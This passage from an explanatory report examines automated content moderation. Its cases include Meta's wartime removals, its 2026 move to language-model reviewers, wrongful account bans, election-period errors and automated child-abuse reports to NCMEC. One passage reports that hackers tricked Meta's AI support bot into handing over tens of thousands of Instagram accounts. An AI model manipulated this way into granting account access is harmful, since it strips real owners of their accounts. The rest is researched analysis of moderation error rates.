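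Nobody outside Meta knows how many other posts were handled the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 takedowns and other restrictions from more than 60 countries and concluded that Meta was censoring support for Palestinians. It says these cases are not necessarily representative, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. However, the Board called the Al-Shifa case typical of the appeals it had been receiving from the region.

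### The hostages video

In the second case, ordinary matching software worked as Meta had configured it. The video showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike on 7 October. About a week later, a Facebook user shared it and urged people to watch it to understand what Israel had gone through. Meta had already put the footage in a matching bank, so its software removed the post.

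At that point the removal was correct under Meta's rules, which banned footage that showed victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even if the person sharing it condemned the attack. The reasons for sharing such footage then changed, as hostages' families posted it to draw attention to their relatives and the Israeli government used it to answer claims that the attacks had never happened. Meta decided to allow it behind a warning screen if users posted it to condemn the kidnappings, report the news, raise awareness or call for the hostages' release.

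Meta took several weeks to apply that decision to everyone. Around 20 October, it began allowing the videos from accounts in its cross-check programme, because it wasn't sure that it had enough reviewers to go further. It extended the exception to all users on 16 November, but only for new posts, and did not announce the change until 5 December. These dates come from the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023). The post in this case was published before 16 November, so the extended exception did not cover it, and Meta restored it only after the Board took up the case.

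Meta could enforce the original ban with almost no human help by matching videos by their fingerprints, but the exception depended on why someone had shared the video, which a fingerprint doesn't show. The shortage of reviewers therefore weakened the first check and also delayed the correction. The Board thought Meta should have acted sooner, and objected that a programme meant to prevent mistakes had given some users more permissive rules than others.

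Meta put warning screens on both restored videos, limited them to adults, and kept them out of Facebook and Instagram recommendations. The Board accepted the warning screens but considered the exclusion from recommendations a disproportionate limit on material of such public interest. A restored post could therefore reach fewer people than if the software had never removed it.

### The case for removing too much

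The Board overturned both removals but agreed with Meta's original ban on the hostage videos. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting footage throughout the first week, and there were serious fears they would livestream executions or torture next. Hostage videos can be part of the threat, since kidnappers use them to pressure governments and families. The Geneva Conventions protect hostages from public curiosity for similar reasons. As after the Christchurch attack, waiting for a reviewer to check each copy would have let more people watch. Meta also did not give users a strike when its matching banks removed a video, and the Board considered this a sensible way to soften a strict rule.

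YouTube defended its choice by citing speed. Mohan said that more than half of the videos it removed that quarter came down before anyone had watched them, and more than 80% before they had ten views. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Google's figure was already 64.7% in the last quarter of 2019, with reviewers in place. But YouTube could not keep its usual review process during the pandemic. A much smaller staff would have faced the same flow of flagged videos, and viewers would have seen some harmful ones before reviewers reached them.

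These arguments are strongest in the first days of an emergency. The Board noted that by the time of the Al-Shifa video, terrorists were no longer using social media to broadcast their attacks in the same way. Journalists had limited access to Gaza, internet connections there kept failing, and ordinary people's videos had become an important source of news. Wrongful removals therefore did more harm than before, while the main reason for risking them had weakened. On 11 December, more than two months after the attack, Meta still had not returned its thresholds to their earlier levels.

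The EFF warned at the start of the pandemic that emergency content moderation measures often outlast the emergency, and in 2026 it judged that this had happened across the industry. YouTube is a partial exception because it returned to human review within months.

### Errors that differ between languages

Meta lowered its removal thresholds for every language used in Israel and Gaza, but this treats Arabic and Hebrew equally only if the classifier is equally good at both. Otherwise, a score of 40% means something different in each language.

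After an earlier round of fighting in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants found that Meta had deleted Arabic content about the violence at a far higher rate than Hebrew content, The Intercept (2022) reported. The gap remained after they adjusted for the number of speakers, and internal data showed that the software also flagged Arabic more often, according to The Hill. A higher removal rate doesn't prove a higher error rate, since one group may have posted more content that broke the rules. But the consultants concluded that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally disadvantaged Palestinians and Arabic speakers. Meta said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted the findings.

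Two sources disagree about a figure from internal Facebook documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. According to the EFF, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". But MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the 77% to human moderators, many of them Moroccans struggling with dialects they didn't know. Both accounts could be partly right, because if Facebook trained its classifiers on its moderators' decisions, as YouTube does, the software would have learned their mistakes.

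The figure probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the company had treated as terrorist content were harmless. It is unlikely to mean that the software deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, because that would have left little Arabic on Facebook. The likelier reading would still be a terrible record, but it doesn't show how many posts were involved. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) dates the documents to late 2020, so the figure is also too old to describe Meta's present systems.

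In smaller languages, the problem was often that no classifier existed. According to TechCentral, in 2020 Facebook had no classifier for misinformation in Burmese or for hate speech in Oromo or Amharic, two of Ethiopia's languages. Speakers of these languages could not have posts wrongly removed by such classifiers, but they had less protection from abuse. Facebook itself thought online posts in these countries were especially likely to lead to real-world harm.

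In 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology found inconsistent, biased and inaccurate labels in the data used to train classifiers for Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, the Arabic of north-west Africa. This was partly because companies had hired too few speakers of these languages to label the data. The EFF, which cites this work, also says that researchers in Arabic-speaking countries still report overzealous moderation. Flawed labels are a good reason to expect more mistakes, but they don't show how many posts a platform wrongly removes in each language.

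A platform's overall accuracy can be high even when its model makes many errors in a less common language. The Oversight Board warns companies not to judge a model by tests that are entirely or mostly in English. Suppose 95% of a test is in English, where the model is wrong 2% of the time, and 5% is in Amharic, where it is wrong 30% of the time. The combined error rate is 3.4%. The company could halve its English errors and report an improvement to 2.45% while making just as many mistakes in Amharic.

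## Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models

YouTube brought its reviewers back within months of sending them home in 2020. In March 2026, with no emergency forcing the change, Meta announced that over the next few years it would hand more of its moderation to advanced AI systems and rely less on the outside companies that supply human reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

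### Half of review requests by June

Meta had long combined automated systems with human reviewers, some of them contractors from firms such as Accenture. Language models are now taking over the reviewers' work. When a classifier defers on a doubtful post, the post may therefore go to another machine-learning model instead of a person.

In early tests that Meta (2026) described as promising, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods.

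The change then happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) gives these figures. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, adds that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the plans, and that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

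Some coverage exaggerated the goal. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and advertisements. The reported goal covers only some categories and counts review requests, not staff. But "half of review requests" understates how much of Meta's moderation is automated, because classifiers and matching banks already removed many posts that never reached a reviewer.

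### The decisions Meta kept for people

Meta said that people would "continue to play a key role" in the riskiest decisions. Its two examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Both are sensible choices because mistakes there are hard to undo, but "key role" is vague. It could mean that a person reads every appeal, or that staff check a sample of appeals that software has already decided.

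The original decision to disable an account was not among the examples. If software makes that decision, a person reviews it only if the owner appeals and the appeal reaches a human reviewer. That reviewer is not a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because the software has already disabled the account.

### How a wrong removal can cost someone an account

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two routes to a permanent ban. One is the strike system, in which Meta removes a post and may add a strike, depending on the violation's severity and context. For most violations, it adds no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. Strikes expire after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later strikes bring tighter restrictions. Meta disables an account when it reaches a set number of strikes, and severe strikes have a separate limit.

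This system protects people well against random mistakes. Suppose an account publishes 1,000 posts a year, every wrong removal brings a strike, the owner never appeals, and ten strikes (a number chosen only for illustration) mean a ban. The table shows how likely the owner is to lose the account in a year through mistakes alone.

| Share of the account's posts wrongly removed | Average wrong strikes in a year | Chance of ten or more |
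|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 0.5% | 5 | about 3% |
| 1% | 10 | about 54% |

At the overall error rate Meta reported, below 0.1%, an average user is unlikely to be banned this way. But a classifier can repeat its mistakes on similar posts, so the risk is higher for someone who posts about breast cancer every day or reports in Arabic from a war. Raising the error rate from 0.1% to 1% makes a ban several million times as likely.

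Under the other route, which the Board calls "one and done", a single post can end an account if Meta considers the violation egregious, as with posting child sexual exploitation material. Even a tiny error rate matters here because one mistake can be enough. If software wrongly detected an egregious violation in one of every ten million posts, it would make 10,000 such errors per hundred billion posts.

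Instagram users get fewer warnings before a ban than Facebook users. Facebook can suspend an account for increasingly long periods, but Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. Users can't easily work out how close they are to losing an account. Meta says on one page that a 30-day restriction on creating content may follow five strikes, and on another that it may follow ten.

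A ban can also spread to a person's other accounts. In the case before the Board, Meta disabled several accounts linked to the same user, and the Board mentions only two of them as also having posted about the victim. Disabling linked accounts can stop someone from harassing people from a spare account, but when the original ban is a mistake, the user wrongly loses the other accounts too. Some people told the Board that they had opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support. Some then lost the new account as well, because Meta forbids banned users from creating another.

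The appeal is the last chance to stop the error, and it may fail quickly. In September 2026 Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. Within minutes of appealing, she received a message that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by the Canadian Press and CBC. She could get replies only from chatbots. The speed of the closure doesn't prove that software made the decision, but a human reviewer would have had very little time to look at twenty years of posts.

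### The Hanson and Rodney cases

Camille Hanson and her husband teach English from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case from a New York Times investigation published in July. Meta never told Hanson which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, so she had nothing specific to dispute in her appeal.

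Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

Rodney's case shows why judging posts more accurately wouldn't prevent every wrongful ban. If hackers post illegal material from a stolen account, a classifier can be right about the post while the company punishes the wrong person. Catching the mistake requires checking who was using the account, which software may be good at. Meta said that in one of its March tests, an AI system recognised a takeover from a combination of a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which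 looks harmless alone.

But hackers have also tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000, and Constantin puts it at 34,000. Neither figure shows how many of those owners later lost their accounts over something a hacker had posted.

Meta replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times raised. This is plausible for Hanson at least, since she received her notification in the same month that Meta announced the new systems. If it is true, these cases can't show that language models make more mistakes than people or earlier software. But the reply doesn't explain why the appeals failed, when Meta had said that people would play a key role in deciding appeals. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

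### The Oversight Board's first case about a ban

Until 2026 the Board could review only individual posts. That June it published its first decision on a permanent ban, in a case Meta had sent it as a pilot. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta had disabled in 2025. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third used a sexual slur against her.

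The Board upheld the ban. It found that the two images were credible threats to shoot the journalist and saw no sign that they were figurative. The account's owner had also ignored repeated warnings. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction prevented only live broadcasts.

Meta's serious mistake was leaving the threats online. It did not review either image promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. Her first complaint led Meta to remove the post with the slur and add a strike. Meta found the threats only after a second complaint. According to the Board, someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. SMEX, a digital rights group that had commented on the case, argued that relying on contacts discriminates against everyone who has none.

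The delay also gave the account's owner less chance to change his behaviour, because he received some penalties only when Meta examined the whole account. Missed violations can therefore compound too. This part of the case supports better automated detection as much as more human reviewers, since a system that had caught the first bullseye would have protected the journalist sooner.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board could not check these stories and called many of them anecdotal. People with a grievance are also more likely to write in,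 so the comments show common complaints but not how often Meta makes mistakes.

The number of wrongful bans could still be large. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons. If Meta were wrong about one account in a thousand, each billion bans would include a million mistakes.

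Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for all platforms instead of formal recommendations to Meta. Several concern appeals:

- Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong, and to see the reason for the ban while they do so.
- An appeal should not put the same information through the same automated process and expect a different answer.
- Companies should give priority to human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation ends an account.

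To illustrate the Board's objection to repeating the same process, suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrongful bans. A careful reviewer who recognises 90% of the mistakes would leave 100 people banned, whereas the original model would leave nearly all 1,000 banned if it only reread the original posts. A different model, or the same model given the user's explanation and the account's login history, might do much better, so the Board accepted that AI could make reviews more accurate.

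Platforms can reasonably object that they can't have a person review billions of bans. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, by Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, proposes requiring human review before a permanent ban only for an "established, human-administered" account. A spammer can use a script to create hundreds of accounts a second, so it would be absurd to have a person review each one. Meta could temporarily restrict a suspicious established account while someone reviews it, which would limit the harm if the suspicion proved right.

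This would again require a reviewer's approval before Meta banned the people with the most to lose. It might not take an enormous staff. If a million established accounts a year came up for a permanent ban and each reviewer handled 50 a day, about 90 full-time reviewers could check them all. Meta would need more reviewers for difficult cases and different languages, but far fewer than it would need to read every flagged post.

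Skeadas and colleagues also want platforms to publish how often they reverse their decisions. The Board asked for the total number of disabled accounts, with "one and done" bans counted separately from bans that result from strikes. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether Hanson and Rodney were rare exceptions. Users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body, though its decisions don't bind Meta.

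### The No Kings suspension

On 17 October 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections, the No Kings coalition held protests against President Trump around the country and encouraged people to vote early. Meta's systems suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m.

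Just after 6 p.m., Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the suspension an error and said that posting, sharing or commenting very often could trigger automated systems. The next day he said instead that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes his statement that the requests "resembled automated bot traffic".

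Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also attributes the suspension to "reading" activity. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports that the tool read at roughly four times the speed of a person. The headline is misleading because, according to the article, Meta apologised for the suspension.

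On the second account, the security system correctly detected that software was reading Instagram but should not have taken the whole account offline. It was looking for bots, not judging the content of posts, so the case doesn't show how well Meta's new moderation models work. Meta did not say whether the system used a learned model or a fixed limit on the rate of requests. Either could cause trouble for a campaign on the day of a protest, because that is when its organisers have the most to read and post.

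Meta's change of explanation was itself a problem. Some organisers and campaign groups suspected censorship, and Meta first pointed them to how often they had posted, which turned out not to be the cause. The coalition also said it had received reports that posts with its hashtag seemed restricted across Meta's platforms. The suspension of one account doesn't confirm those reports, and Stone's explanation doesn't address them.

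### Lula's campaign and the Brazilian court

A week earlier, on 10 October, the re-election campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had complained about Meta to the country's Superior Electoral Court. The campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and restricting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also pointed to errors in automatic translation, which had turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!".

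According to the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, Meta staff acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. A system with no political preference can still make different mistakes about two candidates, because their supporters use different words and share different posts, and these unequal errors can affect voters in much the same way as bias.

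Wallace reports that on 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais, about $98,000. It found Meta's initial response insufficient, and on 19 October gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta's filing listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

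Two hours is short compared with the 36 hours Meta allows for checking a suspicious entry in a matching bank, and the deadline was practical because only two campaigns were involved. But a person would still review a restriction only after it took effect. The No Kings account was visible again after 90 minutes, so a two-hour deadline would not have helped the coalition. The measure covered advertising accounts, while much of Lula's complaint concerned the reach of ordinary posts.

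Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied, in particular because it had not properly explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Without that explanation, the court could hardly judge whether the technical errors were as innocent as Meta claimed. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of valid votes. In early November the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had separately sued the company over account takedowns.

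The research organisation ISD warned in October that relying mainly on crowdsourced and automated systems during a fast-moving election was "an untested proposition". Meta also blamed its systems for wrongly taking down a US Senate candidate's page in Florida that autumn. These cases are too few to show that automation made the elections less fair, but they do show that errors lasting hours or days can matter a great deal when voting is close.

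### Testing the claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta's main defence is that its language models moderate content better than people do. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contains Meta's fullest statement of the evidence. According to Meta, its "latest tests" show that the new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. That would be an improvement on both measures, which adjusting the threshold for flagging content rarely achieves.

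The number of people harmed by mistakes also depends on how many decisions the models make. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes is wrong 4.35% of the time. Meta has not released reviewers' actual error rate with its claim.

| | Decisions | Error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Model, same workload | 1,000,000 | 4.35% | 43,500 |
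| Model, 20% more decisions | 1,200,000 | 4.35% | 52,200 |

Even with fewer mistakes per decision, the model makes more mistakes in total once it makes about 15% more decisions than people did, so the number of wronged users may not fall. The number of decisions could easily grow that much, since software costs less per decision and Meta promotes the new systems' ability to increase capacity in any language. The extra decisions may still be worthwhile if they remove a lot of genuine abuse.

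The claim is also ambiguous about what Meta counted. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 950 correctly and 50 by mistake. If the model makes 13% fewer mistakes on the same material, it wrongly removes 43 or 44 posts. But Meta may mean that the share of removals that are wrong is 13% smaller. In that case, the model, which finds 10% more violations, correctly removes 1,045 posts and wrongly removes about 48. That is only about 5% fewer wrong removals, because the model removes more posts overall.

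As with a test that is mostly in English, a good average could hide worse results in other languages. If people have a 5% error rate in every language, a model with a 4% error rate on 90% of its decisions and a 7.5% error rate on the other 10% would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. Meta's own figures suggest that the gains vary. In March it reported over 60% fewer mistakes for sexual solicitation, so if the two tests are comparable, some other categories must have improved by less than 13% or become worse.

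If Meta compares the model with ordinary reviewers, it also needs someone more reliable than those reviewers to judge which decisions were right. Meta has not explained who did this, how many posts the test included, or which languages and rules it covered.

The choice of judges can change the result considerably. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how common adult nudity was on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the sample. Meta is now starting to use AI for this measurement. If the models used for moderation and measurement made similar mistakes, the statistics would omit some of those mistakes even though they were no less common.

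Meta gave the Financial Times the same 13% and 10% figures, and a spokesman repeated them in July. The company was still using them in November, so they don't show whether the models got better or worse as they took over more work. A company can honestly report a good average from testing even if its models do badly in use, because people change how they write to evade a new system and news events produce posts unlike those in the test.

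### What employees told the Guardian

In November Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Affected users also found it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee said that even knowing someone at Meta, which the threatened journalist had relied on a year or so earlier, might not help.

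The employees also described "skeleton teams". The two summaries of the article differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs reduced some groups by half or two-thirds. Either way, fewer people are available to notice when a model goes wrong.

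These accounts are anecdotal, and staff whose colleagues have lost their jobs may see mostly the new system's failures. Meta responded with its test results, denied any political bias and said that users can appeal. But an average improvement of 13% is compatible with the employees' accounts, which mainly concerned difficult cases and languages other than English. Meta's figure of 98% of people online refers to the languages its systems can work in, and is little evidence of how well they work in each one.

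Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the previous monthly rate. Part of that increase may come from more people knowing where to report a takedown, and the group's total does not separate wrongful bans from justified ones. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing how many account bans its staff overturn on appeal and whether a person or a model made each original decision.

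## Automated reports of child abuse material to the police

US law requires platforms to report child exploitation material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit clearinghouse that passes the reports on to police. A mistake by a platform's software can therefore start a criminal investigation, and people whom Meta wrongly bans over such material may face one as well as losing their accounts.

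### From a platform's scan to a local detective

In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that the law requires companies to report abuse they know about but not to look for it. Companies that do look use two kinds of software. Matching, which is ordinary automation, finds copies of known abuse images, much as Meta's matching banks do. Microsoft released the first widely used matching tool, PhotoDNA, in 2009. Classifiers are learned models that can also flag pictures nobody has seen before. Google developed one in 2018 and shared it with other companies, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

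Matching starts with human review. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies, which held 12.1 million fingerprints at the end of 2025. But matching can't detect images of a child whose abuse began last week, because no one has yet added those images to a list.

When a report arrives, NCMEC's staff and software label the files, look for signs that a child is in immediate danger and try to work out where the offence took place. US cases go to regional task forces, which may close them, investigate or send them to local police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and could trace about 1.9 million to a US state. Most of the rest concerned uploads from other countries.

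### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom the New York Times calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. Mark's phone backed the photographs up to Google, whose classifier flagged them. Two days later Google disabled his account.

He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. His phone service was with Google, so he also lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google turned him down within days. Meanwhile, San Francisco police had obtained search warrants for everything in his account, including his location history and internet searches.

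The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation only in December, from a letter. He appealed to Google again with the police report, but Google still rejected the appeal.

Human reviewers at Google also looked at the photographs, but Claire Lilley, who ran the company's child safety operations, told The New York Times that they had not detected a rash or redness. A rule requiring human review would not have protected Mark, because Google already had one. The reviewers saw the same pictures as the classifier, without the nurse's request, and made the same mistake. In a similar case in Houston, police quickly cleared another father, Cassio, after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his Google account back either.

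Human review added to the suspicion against Mark. After confirming a flag, Google searches the rest of the account, and it found a six-month-old video in Mark's of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer watch the video but thought it was probably a private moment with his wife and son. Google cited it when defending its decision.

These two cases don't show how often such mistakes happen. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If Google was wrong about one account in a thousand, about 270 people wrongly lost their accounts that year, as Mark did.

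### Why police may need a warrant to open a report

In *United States v. Wilson*, by contrast, nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the files before forwarding them, according to Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had reported the images, which were attached to Wilson's emails, because they matched ones that Google employees had earlier classified as abuse material. A San Diego police officer viewed the attachments without a warrant and used what he saw to apply for search warrants.

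The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the private search exception, police can generally look at a file without a warrant if a company has already opened it, because they learn nothing new. The federal appeals court covering California considered this exception in *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021). It held that the officer had gone further than Google, whose software had only compared digital fingerprints, and vacated Wilson's conviction.

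A Google employee had previously seen a matching image, but not Wilson's copy. A federal appeals court in New York later made the same distinction in *United States v. Maher* (reproduced by Hall Approved). The court accepted that a match may well give police sufficient grounds for a warrant, but held that they still need one. Appeals courts have not all agreed, and Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) describes the Wilson ruling as adding to a growing tension among them.

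The warrant adds a judge as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the judge must decide without anyone having seen the picture. Getting a warrant can also add days or even weeks to an investigation, according to Tech Oversight Project's *New Meta System Slows Law Enforcement Efforts to Find, Help Victimized Children* (2024). The same source quotes Shehan as saying that NCMEC also cannot open a file unless the company indicates that it has viewed the file. The rulings would probably not have protected Mark's photographs, since Google's reviewers had already looked at them.

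### Amazon's million false reports

Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before using it to train AI models. In 2025, it sent NCMEC 1,098,047 automated reports from these scans. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of the reports and found that the other 99.60% were false positives. The company retracted the false reports.

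Amazon detected the material by matching, which lawyers and courts tend to treat as nearly certain. But a tool that also recognises altered copies needs a threshold for how close a resemblance counts as a match. Amazon deliberately set what it called an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). A judge or detective who reads only that software found a match can't tell whether the company used a strict threshold or one like Amazon's.

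Amazon scanned billions of items. If the total was two billion, it wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800. False matches still outnumbered real ones by 250 to one because abuse material was rare among the items scanned, like the target in the earlier example of a billion posts.

The reports named no suspect or location, so they probably put nobody under investigation, but they did mislead people. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form, although none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC counted 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times then claimed in a headline that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. The misunderstanding, which Pfefferkorn traces in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*,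 lasted about six months until Bloomberg investigated.

Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, blames both Amazon, which could have explained its reports from the start, and NCMEC, which knew that companies used the box to mean different things. NCMEC told her that it had learned of the false positives only the week before, and that Amazon chose not to give details. AI-generated abuse material is still a real problem. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders possessing, making or trying to make such material.

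Amazon now has people confirm detections from the public web before it reports them. One person checking 500 files a day would have needed about 2,200 working days to check all of the 2025 detections, so ten people could have done it in about a year. The work is distressing, but Amazon's staff eventually had to do it.

### Reports that police cannot use

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) examines the reporting system from the viewpoints of platforms, NCMEC and police. In their Lawfare summary, the researchers describe officers who lack the time to investigate every report that deserves it and feel unable to tell which ones to put first. These officers spend hours on some reports they later wish they had left, and overlook others that only seem minor.

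Police may be unable to act on a report even when the platform has correctly detected abuse. If the report leaves out the user's location, for example, no police force can tell that the case is theirs. NCMEC labels reports "informational" if they contain too little to act on or concern images it has already seen many times. These made up about half of all reports in 2022 and 2023 and 22% in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*. The share fell partly because reporting improved and partly because Meta had begun to combine many copies of a viral image into a single report.

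In March 2026 NCMEC gave Grassley a list of complaints about eight companies that together had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. The table covers six of these companies. The complaints come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), and the companies' changes come from its *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

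| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's complaint | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Many reports had nothing to do with child exploitation | Sends far fewer irrelevant reports |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police could not act on over 80% of the reports they gave feedback on | Adds more chat history and evidence that the suspect knew the child's age |
| Discord | 490,000 | Reports lacked account or location details, or showed only adult or gory content | Provides the missing details and reports less irrelevant content |
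| xAI | 135,000 | Over 90% initially had too little information about the user | Resubmitted past reports with locations |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location, down from 35% in 2024 | Resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised 54,000 more |
| Roblox | 65,000 | Reports about chats failed to identify the child | Identifies victims more clearly |

NCMEC wrote in August that all eight companies had significantly improved. Grassley's office credits his inquiry, but xAI had begun resubmitting its reports before the inquiry opened. Neither summary includes the number of new reports that police can use.

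Meta, which sent nearly 11 million reports, disputed NCMEC's description of its work. One complaint was about a classifier that estimates users' ages. When it classified someone who claimed to be an adult as probably a child, Meta reported the conversation without adequately explaining why. Police then had too little evidence to get a judge's permission to request records. Meta (2026) says it has since added profile text and at least 30 messages of conversation to text-based reports, and now marks cases where only the classifier suggests that the user is a child.

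Meta also found that a coding error at NCMEC was sending the task forces some lower-priority reports that the two organizations had agreed to keep from them. The category for these reports dated from September 2025, and Meta noticed the error the following January. According to Meta, fixing it cut the number of reports not involving abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%. The error was in ordinary routing software, so a better classifier at Meta would not have fixed it.

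### False reports and missed abuse

The argument for reporting generously is that a good report can lead police to an abused child. In February 2026 NCMEC received images of an infant boy's abuse that appeared to be new. Staff used data embedded in the files to find a possible address in Louisiana, and police identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of the referral. Matching against known images probably would not have uncovered the case. A classifier with a threshold high enough that it never flags a family photograph will also miss some cases like this one.

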